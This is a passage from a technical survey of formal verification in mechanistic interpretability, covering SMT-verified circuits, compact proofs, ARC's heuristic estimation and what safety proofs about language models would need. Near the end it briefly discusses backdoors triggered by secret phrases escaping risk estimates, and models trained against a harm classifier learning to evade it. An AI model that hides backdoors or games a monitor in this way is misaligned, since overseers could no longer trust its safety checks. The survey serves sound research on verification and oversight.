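For quotation marks, two prompts differ in irrelevant ways if they have the same opening mark but different surrounding text. Invariance then follows from equivalence, because a program that uses only the opening mark gives the same answer for both prompts, and the circuit has the same output as the program on each. Invariance would be more informative for a circuit that nobody had matched to a program.

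Edge necessity is close to what Hadad and colleagues call local minimality. Each edge matters on at least one input, but a smaller circuit may exist.

Robustness concerns numbers inside the network, so it doesn't cover changes to the wording of a prompt. When D is a finite list, robustness is the only one of the four properties that covers infinitely many cases.

None of the four requires the circuit to agree with the full network, which remains a separate claim.

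### Three routes to a proof

The most direct method is to translate the circuit into constraints and give them to an SMT solver. Ordinary transformers contain curved functions that solvers handle badly, so Somani trains networks with simpler parts. LeakyReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small constant and leaves positive ones unchanged, replaces GPT-2's usual activation function. Sparsemax replaces softmax in the attention heads. For two tokens with scores $s_1$ and $s_2$, sparsemax gives the first a weight of $(1 + s_1 - s_2)/2$, cut off at 0 and 1. Scores of 0.7 and 0.1 produce weights of 0.8 and 0.2, while a lead of 1 or more produces weights of exactly 1 and 0. Both functions consist of straight pieces, but the scores still come from multiplying queries by keys, which is computationally demanding to encode.

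If a circuit is too hard to encode, a researcher can train a small ReLU network, called a surrogate, to copy the circuit's choices. The solver then looks for an input on which the program and the surrogate disagree. A proof that no such input exists applies to the circuit only if the surrogate makes the same choice as the circuit on every input in the domain.

The remaining route is to change the model. Somani replaces the scoring step of an attention head with a short program, leaves it in place when the model runs, and verifies the circuit that contains it. Somani calls the modified head a program head.

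### A model with 8,000 parameters

Somani first tried direct encoding on a transformer with about 8,000 parameters and a 32-token vocabulary. The model learned to close quotation marks and to choose between a square and a curly closing bracket. Each task has 128 possible inputs. The quotation-mark circuit has three edges and the bracket circuit has six. The solver verified all four properties for both circuits, with $\epsilon = 0.01$.

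The robustness proof depended partly on the training run. When Somani retrained the model with the same design, the verifier returned "unknown" for half the inputs in each task, and reducing $\epsilon$ to 0.001 didn't help. The obstacle was BandNorm, a piecewise-linear substitute for layer normalisation that Somani designed to suit solvers. A model retrained without normalisation passed at every value of $\epsilon$ Somani tried.

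Without the final normalisation, a formula can replace the solver's search. The logit of token $t$ is then $u_t \cdot r + b_t$, where $r$ is the final residual vector and $u_t$ and $b_t$ are constants. Suppose the circuit chooses $y$, which leads a rival $t$ by $m$. If each coordinate of $r$ moves by at most $\epsilon$, the lead shrinks by at most $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values in $u_y - u_t$. The choice therefore survives every such change exactly when

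$$m > \epsilon\,\|u_y - u_t\|_1$$

For example, if $u_y - u_t = (2, -1, 1)$, the absolute values add up to 4. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, a lead of 0.1 can fall no lower than 0.06, and it stays positive for any $\epsilon$ below 0.025. Somani calls this limit the certified radius.

Removing normalisation also meant that encoding the circuit took fewer constraints. A five-edge quotation-mark circuit needed about 113,000 constraints per edge with BandNorm and 66,000 without it. A circuit with program heads needed about 31,000.

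### A program that fitted every example

Somani had tried using a surrogate in an earlier project, *Symbolic Circuit Distillation* (2026), on circuits from the weight-sparse transformers of Gao and colleagues. The software trained the surrogate to match the circuit on its whole domain, typically all sequences of 5 to 10 tokens from a small alphabet. It then searched for a matching Python program among candidates built from a few templates, such as counters, switches that flip when a certain token appears, and small state machines.

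Several programs can close quotation marks correctly in ordinary examples. One might remember the first mark and another the last, but both give the same output when an example has only one mark. The software's program for the quotation-mark circuit, described earlier, fitted every example used to select it, but the solver refuted it with a three-symbol input. No other program in that template family matched the circuit on every input in the domain, though a richer family might contain one that does. For the bracket circuit, the solver proved that a short program matched the surrogate on every input in the domain.

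Confirming that a surrogate copies the circuit on every input requires running the circuit on every input. Comparing the program with those same outputs would show whether it matches the circuit, without a surrogate or solver. If someone checks the surrogate only on a sample, the solver can still prove a claim about the surrogate, but the evidence that the claim holds for the circuit is only statistical.

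Good accuracy can hide faults even in networks trained from the start to be programs. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026) describes one such program that correctly counts seven occurrences but can't report the result, because seven is not among its possible answers.

### When training goes around the program

A program head selects which tokens to read based on their identities and positions. Two learned matrices, $W_V$ and $W_O$, still determine what the head copies from those tokens and how it writes the result into the residual stream. The selection is fixed for any given prompt, so the solver no longer has to handle products of queries and keys.

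Somani accepted a program if it led to the same choice of token on every input in the domain, even if its attention pattern differed from the original head's. The overlap between the positions read by the programs and by the original heads was between 0.69 and 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match. Hayes and colleagues instead selected programs by how well their attention patterns matched those of the original heads.

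Inserting programs into the 8,000-parameter model disrupted it, so Somani trained it further to restore its performance. The model soon performed the task again, but it no longer depended on the programs. In one run, its output probabilities almost exactly matched the target even though it could bypass the programs. Somani then added a penalty that made each program head individually important, and the mechanism moved to a head later in the network.

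In the method that finally worked, Somani suppressed the program heads one at a time and together, in the full model and in the circuit alone. Somani also replaced the newly recruited head with a program. The resulting circuits had no neural attention scoring left and passed all four checks. Since training produced two ways to bypass the programs even in a model this small, good performance after inserting a program is poor evidence that the model uses it.

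### Removing normalisation at GPT-2 scale

Somani trained a GPT-2-sized network with sparsemax, LeakyReLU and ordinary layer normalisation, whose divisors change with the input. Somani then trained it for another 5,000 steps to replace those divisors with fixed ones. The fixed divisors for the network's 25 normalisation steps ranged from about 0.03 in the early layers to 0.30 near the output. Dividing by a fixed number is equivalent to rescaling the neighbouring weights, so Somani could merge the divisors into the weights and delete the normalisation. A network with fixed divisors also meets the condition for Huang and colleagues' exact translation into a program.

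Removing normalisation raised the network's average loss from 3.1969 to 3.2056, or about 0.9% higher perplexity. The extra training may have hidden some of this effect. The finished network had about 7% higher perplexity than an ordinary GPT-2-sized network that Somani trained on the same text, and sparsemax caused most of that difference. A network trained from scratch with BandNorm, sparsemax and LeakyReLU had about 22% higher perplexity than the ordinary one. At this size, removing normalisation after training therefore worked much better than training with a version designed for solvers.

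### Sparse circuits that were almost exact

Somani then searched this network for sparse circuits that close quotation marks or brackets. To guard against circuits that merely fitted the examples, Somani fixed the rules in advance and held back some prompts until after choosing a circuit. A held-back set could not be used as a test again once Somani had looked at it.

In three rounds of testing on new prompts, sparse circuits that had made no errors on the development prompts got 247 of 256, 255 of 256 and 511 of 512 right. Even one miss disproves the claim that a circuit is right on every prompt. If the 512 prompts were a random sample, one miss would be compatible with an error rate of up to about 0.9% at 95% confidence, which many applications could tolerate.

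Several of the bracket circuits failed on a single prompt, where the two candidates' scores were close. Somani therefore changed the selection rule before the last round to prefer the circuit with the widest lead on its worst prompt, even if it had more edges. The quotation-mark circuit in that round still missed one prompt.

The sparse circuits were simple enough to turn into code, but they were not exact. Somani eventually found an exact bracket circuit, but it kept all 144 of the network's attention heads, so a program extracted from it would have to account for every one of them.

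This result doesn't prove that the network needs all 144 heads to choose a bracket. There are $2^{144}$ possible sets of heads, and Somani's search tried only a tiny fraction of them, so a smaller exact circuit may exist.

### Three edges and 1,280 prompts

The first version of the preprint concluded that a solver could not yet handle circuits at GPT-2 scale directly. For the July version, Somani built a quotation-mark circuit that would be easy to verify. Somani replaced the selected attention heads with program heads and froze every parameter except the program heads' $W_V$ and $W_O$ matrices. Somani then recorded a hash of the frozen parameters, a short fingerprint that would reveal any later change to them.

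This restriction prevents the problem that appeared in the small model. Deleting a program head also removes everything that its trained matrices contribute. With the program heads deleted, the network therefore behaves exactly as it did before the training. If $L$ stands for deleting those heads and $\widetilde{M}$ for the modified network,

$$L(\widetilde{M}_{\text{after}})(x) = L(\widetilde{M}_{\text{before}})(x) \quad \text{for every input } x$$

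Training is guaranteed not to create a new way to bypass the programs on any input, including inputs outside the listed prompts. However, any bypass the network already had remains.

The finished circuit is a chain of three edges that runs from the token embeddings to the first MLP layer, then to a program head, and then to the logits. It resembles the quotation-mark circuit that Gao and colleagues found in a sparse transformer.

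The verifier handles one prompt at a time. Within a prompt, the program's selection is constant, and the verifier can determine the sign of each LeakyReLU's input. The circuit then reduces to two exact fractions, the logits of the single and the double quotation mark. Somani reports the following results.

| Property | Result on 1,280 prompts |
|---|---|
| Equivalence | Holds on all 1,280 |
| Invariance | Holds on all 1,280 |
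| Edge necessity | Deleting any one edge changes the choice on 640 |
| Robustness | Holds for $\epsilon = 0.01$, with a smallest certified radius of 0.01515 |

The entire calculation took about 67 seconds. To check this shortcut, Somani also encoded the full, unsimplified circuit for eight of the prompts and got identical results.

The edge-necessity result is almost inevitable for a chain, because cutting any link stops information about the opening mark from reaching the logits. The circuit then gives the same answer for every prompt. If each mark is needed for half the prompts, that answer differs from the intact circuit's on exactly half of them. Edge necessity would be more informative for a circuit with several branches.

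The 1,280 prompts are all the development and sealed prompts from the last round of the search, including the one that the earlier quotation-mark circuit had missed. Somani used all of them to build the new circuit, leaving none for an independent test, and makes no claim about other prompts. Somani also reports that a solver found a counterexample outside the list, an artificial input of at most three tokens. The preprint doesn't print the tokens, but the counterexample means that the claim can't extend to every short text.

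### A backup route in the original network

The original model still chose the correct closing quotation mark on 1,256 of 1,280 prompts (98%) after both of the heads that Somani had selected were ablated. Other parts of the network must therefore carry enough information about the opening mark to choose the closing one. Somani froze those parts, so the modified network has the same backup route.

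This is compatible with the proof that every edge of the circuit is necessary, because an edge can be essential to the circuit even if the full network hardly needs it. Somani tests each edge after setting the rest of the network to zero, which also removes the backup route.

The backup route limits what people can do with the verified program. If a developer deleted the program heads to stop the model from closing quotation marks, the model would still close them on almost all of these prompts. The proof also doesn't establish that the full modified network always follows the program, since the backup route adds to the same two logits and could in principle outweigh the circuit. Running the full network on the listed prompts would show whether it follows the program on them, but there is no guarantee for any other prompts.

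Such redundancy may be common, since Hayes and colleagues could also delete many heads from GPT-2 and TinyLlama with little effect on benchmark scores.

### What the solver and exact arithmetic add

Ordinary enumeration is enough to settle three of the four properties: equivalence, invariance and edge necessity. It would take 5,120 runs, with the circuit and its three damaged versions each run on all 1,280 prompts. Somani notes that enumeration is also enough for equivalence on the 128-input tasks. Robustness covers infinitely many disturbances, but the formula for a network without normalisation reduces it to one calculation per prompt. The solver therefore only has to compare numbers at GPT-2 scale.

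Comparing logits as exact fractions also prevents rounding from putting two nearly equal ones in the wrong order. But the proof is about the exact circuit, while the computer runs a rounded version. Somani tests that the two versions agree but doesn't prove it.

The certified radius could help close this gap. Suppose someone proved that rounding always moves each coordinate of the circuit's final residual vector by less than 0.015. Those errors would then not change the circuit's choice on any of the 1,280 prompts, provided the last step, computing the logits, was accurate enough. Such a proof should be much easier for a three-edge circuit than for a full network.

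A solver would be most useful on a domain too large to list. There are about $10^{30}$ sequences of 20 tokens from a 32-token vocabulary, so nobody could run a circuit on all of them, but a solver might prove a claim about the whole set by reasoning about the constraints. Somani's proofs have not yet reached such domains. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* reports a similar limit for programs that researchers train into a network from the start, because the computation needed for verification restricts the correctness checks to small domains.

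## Does understanding a circuit make proofs about the whole network shorter?

Running a network on every possible input proves its accuracy exactly, but this works only if the domain is small enough to list. A larger domain requires a shorter proof, and understanding how the network works might help find one. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this idea on small transformers that find the largest of four numbers. One of their proofs took about four million times less computation than checking every input, and still certified 95% accuracy. Proofs that used even less computation certified much lower accuracy, and nobody has yet obtained a useful bound of this kind for a whole language model.

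### Why a wrong explanation cannot make the theorem false

The theorem is about the original network M, with no circuit or extracted program in its place. It has the form

$$\Pr_{x \sim D}\big[M(x) \text{ is correct}\big] \;\ge\; b$$

where $x$ is a random input from the domain and $b$ is the number that the proof certifies.

The proof combines a program $B$, which computes a number from a network's weights, with a mathematical argument that $B(M')$ never exceeds the true accuracy of $M'$, for any network $M'$ of the same design. Running $B$ on the actual network gives a lower bound $b$ on its accuracy, and a record of that run completes the proof. The argument is short compared with the record, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the run.

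The researchers' explanation of the network affects only how they design $B$. Suppose they believe that the network attends mostly to the largest number. They can write $B$ to measure from the weights how far this is true, and to count as an error every input for which it can't establish that the network is right. If their belief is wrong, $b$ falls, perhaps to 0, but the network's accuracy is still at least $b$. When researchers verify an extracted program, an unfaithful extraction can leave them with a valid proof about a program that behaves differently from the network.

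### A network that finds the largest number

Each input is a list of four numbers between 0 and 63, so there are $64^4$ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs. The network has one attention head, no MLP and about 8,300 weights. Gross and colleagues trained 151 such networks from different random starting points, with an average accuracy of 99.92%.

Apart from small effects of position, the logits are a sum of two terms:

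$$M(x) \approx \sum_{s=1}^{4} \alpha_s\, v(x_s) + r(x_4)$$

Here $\alpha_s$ is the share of attention the head gives to position $s$, $v(x_s)$ is the list of logits the head adds when it attends to the number $x_s$, and $r(x_4)$ is a direct path from the last number to the output.

The attention circuit favours large numbers, giving each number on average about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, almost regardless of which number comes last. The copying circuit then raises the logit of whatever number the head attends to by an average of about 22 relative to the other logits. Entries on the direct path are only about 2.5 in size.

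For the list 12, 40, 39, 5, these averages give 77% of the attention to 40 and 23% to 39. The logit for 40 therefore leads the logit for 39 by about 12, and the network answers correctly. In a list with one 40 and three 39s, the 40 receives only 53% of the attention, and its lead shrinks to about 1.5, which the direct path could overturn.

Copying is unreliable for numbers up to about 6, but this rarely matters, because only about one list in 7,000 contains no larger number.

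### How each part of the explanation removes cases

The brute-force proof runs the network on all 16.8 million lists. It needs no explanation of how the network works and gives the exact accuracy, but it takes about $2^{47}$ operations (140 trillion).

The next proof uses the fact that attention is a weighted average. If the largest and last numbers stay fixed, a mixture of other numbers can't do more harm than the worst of them alone. The proof can therefore show that the network is right on 12, 30, 40, 5 by checking simpler lists with the same largest and last numbers, such as 12, 12, 40, 5 and 30, 30, 40, 5. These lists contain at most three different numbers. Because order hardly affects these networks, the proof can also assume the worst order without weakening its result much. Fewer than 180,000 cases remain. The program also computes each path's contributions once and reuses them,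 which brings the total to about $2^{25}$ operations (34 million). Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof because the number of cases grows with the cube of the vocabulary size.

A sub-cubic proof can't check every combination of three numbers. Instead, it uses the finding that attention depends mainly on a number's size, so numbers well below the largest receive little attention. The proof groups these small numbers together and assumes that the head copies whichever would do the most harm. For the direct path, it likewise finds the most harm that any last number could do and assumes that much every time. This reduces the number of operations to about $2^{21}$ (2 million).

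The table gives averages over the 151 networks. The last column is the number of free parameters someone would still have to measure to describe the network's behaviour fully if the structure the proof assumes were exactly right.

| Proof | Operations | Certified accuracy | Lists not certified | Unexplained parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% | 13,000 | $2^{30}$ |
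| Cubic | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% | 790,000 | $2^{14}$ |
| Sub-cubic | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% | 5.0 million | $2^{13}$ |

The largest saving, from $2^{47}$ to $2^{25}$ operations, required little knowledge of what the network had learned. Most of it came from computing each path's contributions once and reusing them, which requires knowing only the network's design. The argument about mixtures also holds for any one-layer transformer of this design, but together with the worst-order assumption it cuts the number of cases only about 90-fold. Using the detailed account of the attention circuit cut the operations by a further factor of 16, but the certified accuracy fell by 25 percentage points.

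The sub-cubic result also depends on how carefully the proof combines its worst cases. Suppose the correct answer's lead is the sum of two terms that both depend on a number $y$. The first is 0 if $y$ is small and 10 if $y$ is large. The second is within 1 of 10 if $y$ is small and within 1 of 0 if $y$ is large. The total is never below 9, but minimising each term separately gives −1, because it treats $y$ as small in the first term and large in the second. Moving the second term's average for each value of $y$ into the first term makes the first term 10 in both cases. The leftover is at least −1, so the bound becomes 9. Without this step, the sub-cubic proof certified an average of only 34.9%.

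Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies. Those whose computation grows most slowly with network size certified an accuracy of about 28% to 32%, and on networks this small they took almost as much computation as the other sub-cubic proofs.

The bound can also measure how good an explanation is. Some proofs treat attention as depending only on the size of the number attended to. Across the 151 networks, the bounds tended to be higher where this approximation was more accurate, even though the proofs were not longer.

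### Worst-case ablation and compounding errors

In their proofs, Gross and colleagues set the unexplained parts of a network to the most harmful values those parts could take, which they call pessimal ablation. Ordinary ablation sets them to zero or to an average. If the network still gives the right answer under pessimal ablation, the unexplained parts can't change that answer, whatever their actual values.

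The drawback is that the error bound can be very large even when the individual errors are small. Suppose each stage of a calculation adds 100 numbers and divides the total by 10, and each number starts with an error of about 0.01. If the errors are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, they mostly cancel, and the typical error is still about 0.01 after three stages. If they all have the same sign, the error grows tenfold at each stage and reaches 10 after three. A proof has to allow for an error of 10 unless it rules out that case.

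Gross and colleagues ran into this problem inside a single attention head. The attention scores come from a product of several matrices, each the sum of a very simple matrix and a small remainder that looks like random noise. The remainders have little effect on the actual product. But when the researchers bounded each remainder separately and assumed the worst combination, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude too large, which made the certified accuracy worthless. Multiplying the matrices out would show that the errors are small, but the proof was meant to avoid that computation.

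More interpretability research may not solve this problem. Researchers could use a pattern in the remainders to shorten the proof if they found one, but if the remainders are only noise, there may be no short reason why they cancel. Gross and colleagues suspect that this is often true across a network's layers. Similar growth loosens the bounds of general-purpose verifiers and of Ladner and Althoff's layer-by-layer certificates.

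### Adding an MLP

The networks that find the largest number have no MLP, although MLPs perform much of the computation in ordinary transformers. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers modulo 59, so that 50 + 20 gives 11. Earlier researchers had described the MLP's inputs and outputs in such networks, but had established what its 512 neurons compute together only by running it on every input.

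The network represents numbers as angles on a circle. By the time the signal reaches the MLP, the angle for $a + b$ is only half as large as it should be, and the MLP doubles it. Yip and colleagues found that the neurons do this by approximating an area under a curve:

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b) + \phi\right)\right] \cos(kc + 2\phi)\, d\phi \;=\; \tfrac{2}{3}\cos\big(k(a+b-c)\big)$$

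The right side is largest when the candidate answer $c$ is correct. The constant $k$ is one of a few frequencies that the network uses. Each neuron has its own angle $\phi_i$ and contributes one rectangle, whose height is the curve's height at $\phi_i$. The sum of the neurons' outputs approximates the area under the curve.

This explanation gives an error bound that takes little computation. Yip and colleagues split each ReLU into a linear half, which they can summarise exactly, and a remaining half. For the remaining half, the slope of the curve never exceeds 2, so at an angle $\phi$ the rectangle's height is wrong by at most $2|\phi - \phi_i|$. The bound on the total error depends on how evenly the neurons' angles are spaced, not on $a$, $b$ or $c$, so one calculation over the neurons covers all 3,481 pairs of inputs and every candidate answer.

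For the four frequencies in their main network, the proven limits on the error were between 48% and 70% of the average size of the integral, while the actual errors were 3% to 5%. A limit of 100% would be worthless, because replacing the MLP's contribution with zero would do as well. The proof is loose because a rectangle that is too tall is often next to one that is too short, and the researchers have no way to account for the cancellation without a lot more computation.

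Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks, and in 100 of them every neuron used the same main frequency for its input and output. They calculated error bounds for each frequency in those 100 networks. The actual errors were below 10% in 82% of cases, and in those cases the median bound was 40%, compared with 85% for a method that ignores the explanation. These bounds apply to only one part of the MLP's calculation and don't certify the network's accuracy.

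### Choosing between two explanations

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, certified the accuracy of whole networks that include ReLU units. Each of the 100 networks has one hidden layer and takes as input two of the 120 possible rearrangements of five objects, $x$ and $y$. It must name the single rearrangement $x \star y$ that combines them. There are 14,400 possible input pairs.

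Wu and colleagues found a structure in such networks that two earlier groups of researchers, who had explained them in different ways, had both missed. The networks represent a rearrangement by how it shuffles a small set of points, such as five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space. If a network did this perfectly, its score for a candidate $z$ would depend only on $x^{-1} \star z \star y^{-1}$, where $x^{-1}$ is the rearrangement that undoes $x$. This expression equals "change nothing" exactly when $z$ is the right answer. The right answer would then lead by the same amount on every pair, so running an idealised network on one pair would establish the lead for all 14,400.

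The real network's logits can differ from the idealised ones, so the verifier also bounds this difference. As in the transfer condition for extracted programs, a pair counts as correct only if the idealised lead is too large for the difference to overcome. Here, though, a pair that fails the test lowers the certified accuracy but doesn't invalidate the theorem.

| Explanation used in the proof | Average certified accuracy | Average time |
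|---|---|---|
| None (brute force) | 100% | 2.20 s |
| Shuffled points, all 100 networks | 50.4% | 0.75 s |
| Shuffled points, the 55 networks with no known departure from the explanation | 91.7% | – |
| One of the earlier explanations (cosets) | 0% | – |

Certified accuracy averaged 50.4%, but the proof certified at least 95% for 45 of the networks and 0% for about half. When Wu and colleagues examined the failures, they found that many of those networks do work differently. In some, for example, the neurons don't cover every pair of points. The failed proofs thus helped identify networks that the researchers didn't understand. Checking was only three times faster than brute force, but the speedup grows in proportion to the number of rearrangements.

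The earlier explanation received a bound of 0% on every network, although experiments that changed activations inside a network had seemed to favour it. Wu and colleagues repeated those experiments on a network for which the explanation can't be right, and the results still seemed to favour it. In this case, a proof distinguished good explanations from bad ones better than interventions did. A bound of 0% is still weak evidence against an explanation, because researchers may make unnecessarily pessimistic choices when they turn the explanation into a verifier. Wu and colleagues accept that the earlier explanation contains correct observations.

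### Generating the proofs automatically

In all three projects, people worked out the explanation and wrote the proof strategy by hand for one kind of network. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) rates compact proofs as a promising way to judge explanations, but says that nobody knows how to get informative bounds for much larger models.

The researchers behind *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) propose to automate the work with a crosscoder. This is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it uses one list of features to rebuild a model's activations at many layers at once. A general recipe for turning a crosscoder into a proof would apply to any model that has one. The recipe bounds the gap $\varepsilon_l$ between the model's activations at layer $l$ and the rebuilt ones:

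$$\varepsilon_l \;\le\; K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + \tau_l$$

$K_l$ is the largest factor by which layer $l$ can magnify a difference between two inputs. The new error $\tau_l$ is the gap between what layer $l$ computes from the previous layer's rebuilt activations and the crosscoder's rebuilt activations for layer $l$. In the earlier example of replacement networks, where each layer could triple an error and add 0.1, this bound would reach 4.0 after four layers.

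Part of $\tau_l$ comes from interactions between features. If several features feed the same neuron, ReLU mixes them, and a proof that treats each feature separately misses the combined effect. In TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a small model that writes children's stories, the strongest feature at a neuron supplied only 30% of the total feature input on average. Training crosscoders with a penalty on the other features raised this share to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy, and to 80% with a 20% larger reconstruction error.

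They also tested how well the model worked when they kept only the strongest feature at each neuron in one layer. With a standard crosscoder, this preserved about 10% of the performance recovered with all the features. With a moderate penalty, it preserved 63%, so one might be able to leave more of the interactions out of a short proof. A stronger penalty did more harm, roughly halving the performance recovered with all the features.

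The researchers report meaningful bounds for individual MLP layers but not for the full model, where the error terms are still too large. One could also retrain a network to fit its explanation more closely, which would shrink the unexplained remainder. Ayonrinde and Jaburi listed a paper on this as forthcoming in 2025. A proof obtained this way would apply to the retrained network, as Somani's does.

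### Assuming independence instead of proving it

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work of Gross and colleagues, draws a more pessimistic conclusion from it. In *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, ARC argues that provable guarantees are unworkable as a long-term goal for large networks. A proof has to allow for every way the parts of a network could interact, including ways unrelated to the behaviour in question. Ruling these out means proving that a pattern is absent, which is often extremely hard.

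ARC uses the digits of π to illustrate how it wants to reason about networks. Nobody has proven that a tenth of π's decimal digits are zeros, but people know of no pattern that favours one digit over another, so a tenth is the natural estimate. Similarly, a heuristic explanation of a network uses whatever structure researchers have found and assumes that everything else is independent. Its conclusion is provisional, just as the estimate for π would change if someone found a pattern in the later digits.

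Interpretability researchers often reason heuristically already. Suppose one neuron in an image network detects curves and passes its signal to a later neuron. A proof about the later neuron would have to rule out a third neuron that cancels the signal. In a heuristic explanation, researchers assume there is no such neuron until someone finds one.

ARC published a heuristic analysis, by Gabriel Wu, of the networks that find the largest number. It roughly follows the cubic proof but estimates the error terms instead of taking their worst-case values. Its accuracy estimates are much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds are. In the three-stage calculation above, the same approach would give an error of about 0.01 instead of 10.

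The drawback is that the estimate may be too high or too low. If the errors in that calculation all came from one unnoticed cause, they would not cancel, and the true error could be 1,000 times the estimate. Later discoveries about the network could overturn an estimated accuracy of 99.9%, but not a certified accuracy of 70%. ARC hopes to make such estimates reliable by searching thoroughly for structure, though the search could miss some.

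### Surprise accounting

Without a proof, researchers need another way to tell a good explanation from a bad one. ARC's method, surprise accounting, adds the number of bits needed to state the explanation to the number of bits of surprise that remain in the behaviour once the explanation is known. An event of probability $p$ has a surprise of $\log_2(1/p)$ bits. A lower total means a better explanation. The first quantity corresponds to the length of a proof, and the second to the looseness of its bound.

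ARC gives the example of a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. Its two halves are joined by a final OR gate, and it outputs "true" on all 256 possible inputs. With no explanation, each output carries one bit of surprise, the same as a coin landing heads, for a total of 256 bits.

| What the explanation points out | Bits to state it | Surprise left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
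| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR, which outputs "true" for three in four random inputs | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Wherever one half has an AND, the other also has an OR | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The explanation in the last row shows that one half of the circuit always outputs the opposite of the other, so one of them is always true. In this case, the best explanation is a proof. The explanation in the second row isn't a proof, but it takes only one bit to state and removes more than half of the surprise. The length of an explanation matters in the third row, where describing the pattern of NOT gates takes almost as many bits as it saves until someone notices the other gates.

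The method also allows for behaviour that has no neat explanation. If a network has simply memorised a list of facts, a lookup table may have the lowest total, and ARC would then accept the table as a good enough explanation.

### Estimating rare failures

ARC has since adopted the more concrete goal of outperforming random sampling, as described in its *Competing with sampling*. Random sampling estimates how often a network does something by running it on random inputs. ARC conjectures that a method based on the network's structure can always do at least as well. *Low probability estimation*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, presents this as a possible definition of mechanistic interpretability.

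Such a method would be most useful for rare failures, which random tests usually miss, because an estimate calculated from the weights doesn't require observing a failure.

ARC's latest results concern MLPs with random weights. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that, for networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the best algorithms estimated the average output more accurately than sampling did, for amounts of computation spanning seven orders of magnitude. In some cases they matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the computation, and their advantage was even larger for rare outputs. The paper also describes using these estimates to train one network to imitate another, which worked as a demonstration but did not outperform ordinary training. ARC has opened a contest to improve the algorithms, with at least $100,000 in prizes according to *Announcing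 the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*.

Random networks are a favourable test for a method that assumes independence, because their weights are independent. Training introduces structure, which the method has to find before its estimates can be trusted. ARC reports some progress on trained two-layer MLPs, which are far simpler than language models.

A deliberately hidden behaviour would be harder still. Suppose someone trains a network to misbehave whenever a secret phrase appears. If the explanation omits that mechanism, the estimated risk could be close to zero even though the real risk is the chance that someone uses the phrase. ARC expects that it will need to build its explanations during training, partly to account for such backdoors. It has not shown that this works, and its executive director calls the agenda "an ambitious bet" in *Returning to ARC*.

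## What would a safety proof about a large language model require?

So far, researchers have proven claims about quotation marks, sums and small changes to images. A proof that a large language model is safe would need an equally exact statement of what "safe" means. It would also have to cover every prompt the model might receive and every route inside the model that could lead to a forbidden output. The table lists some claims people might want to prove, starting with the easiest to write down.

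| Claim | What people need before they can state it formally |
|---|---|
| The model never picks a certain token after any of 1,000 listed prompts | Nothing more |
| Feature A cannot change the output unless feature B is active | The location of both features in the model |
| An AI agent never deletes a file that it did not create | A model of the computer's file system |
| The model never helps anyone cause harm | A definition of harm and a model of how people use its answers |
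| The model never deceives anyone | A definition of deception, and probably a way to read the model's beliefs |

### Claims that are ready for a proof

If $T_{\text{bad}}$ is a list of forbidden tokens, the first claim is

$$\operatorname*{arg\,max}_t M_t(x) \notin T_{\text{bad}} \quad \text{for every } x \in D$$

The second claim takes slightly more work. Suppose feature $a$ carries instructions for making a drug, and feature $g$ is active only when the operator has switched on a mode for chemists. Let $M(x; a \leftarrow v)$ be the model's output when a researcher sets $a$ to the value $v$, and let $V$ be the range of values that $a$ can take. The claim is then

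$$g(x) = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; M(x; a \leftarrow v) = M(x) \quad \text{for every } x \in D \text{ and } v \in V$$

This theorem would be about numbers inside the model. Researchers would need separate evidence that $a$ carries the instructions and that no other feature does.

A claim can be exact and still give little protection. The easiest way to guarantee that a model never writes a certain token is to make the software that picks the next token skip it. That software picks every token, so the proof needs no knowledge of the weights. But the model could still convey the banned information by spelling the word with smaller tokens, using a synonym or switching to another language, and the theorem would remain true.

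### Harm and deception

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, David Dalrymple and colleagues consider the requirement that a chatbot never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on the reader's circumstances, such as which other medicines they take. One could instead require that the model never give advice it believes to be harmful, but the verifier would then need a reliable way to extract beliefs from a network. People also disagree about what counts as harm in borderline cases.

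Deception is also hard to define. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, call a system safe if it never makes a false claim. They argue that if people assume a system is safe in this sense, it cannot both be safe and always match human ability. Their definition is exact enough to support a theorem, but it differs from the ordinary meaning of honesty because it rules out honest mistakes and allows true statements chosen to mislead. Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, gives the example of a genuine photograph that misleads people when presented out of context.

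A developer could train a second network, K, to recognise harmful text instead of defining it, and then try to prove that the model never writes anything K flags. Such a theorem would be exact, but it would still hold if the model wrote harmful text that K misses. Dalrymple and colleagues allow for specifications that contain neural networks, but they also warn that a measure which tracks harm well in normal situations may stop doing so once a system optimises against it. For example, training a model until K flags nothing could teach the model to write harmful text that K doesn't recognise.

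*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists extracting verified code from machine-learned systems as a research priority and describes it as a form of capability reduction. Its example is a physicist who can program an algorithm for steering a rocket but not the one they use to recognise their own mother. Replacing a network with verified code would therefore preserve only the skills that a person or AI system could write down and specify.

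### A safety claim covers every path

One working circuit is enough to show that a model can do something. To show that a model never does something, a proof has to account for everything else in the network too. Suppose $y$ is an allowed token and $t$ a forbidden one. Let $c(x)$ be the lead of $y$ over $t$ in a circuit running on its own, and let $r(x)$ be the change that the rest of the network makes to that lead:

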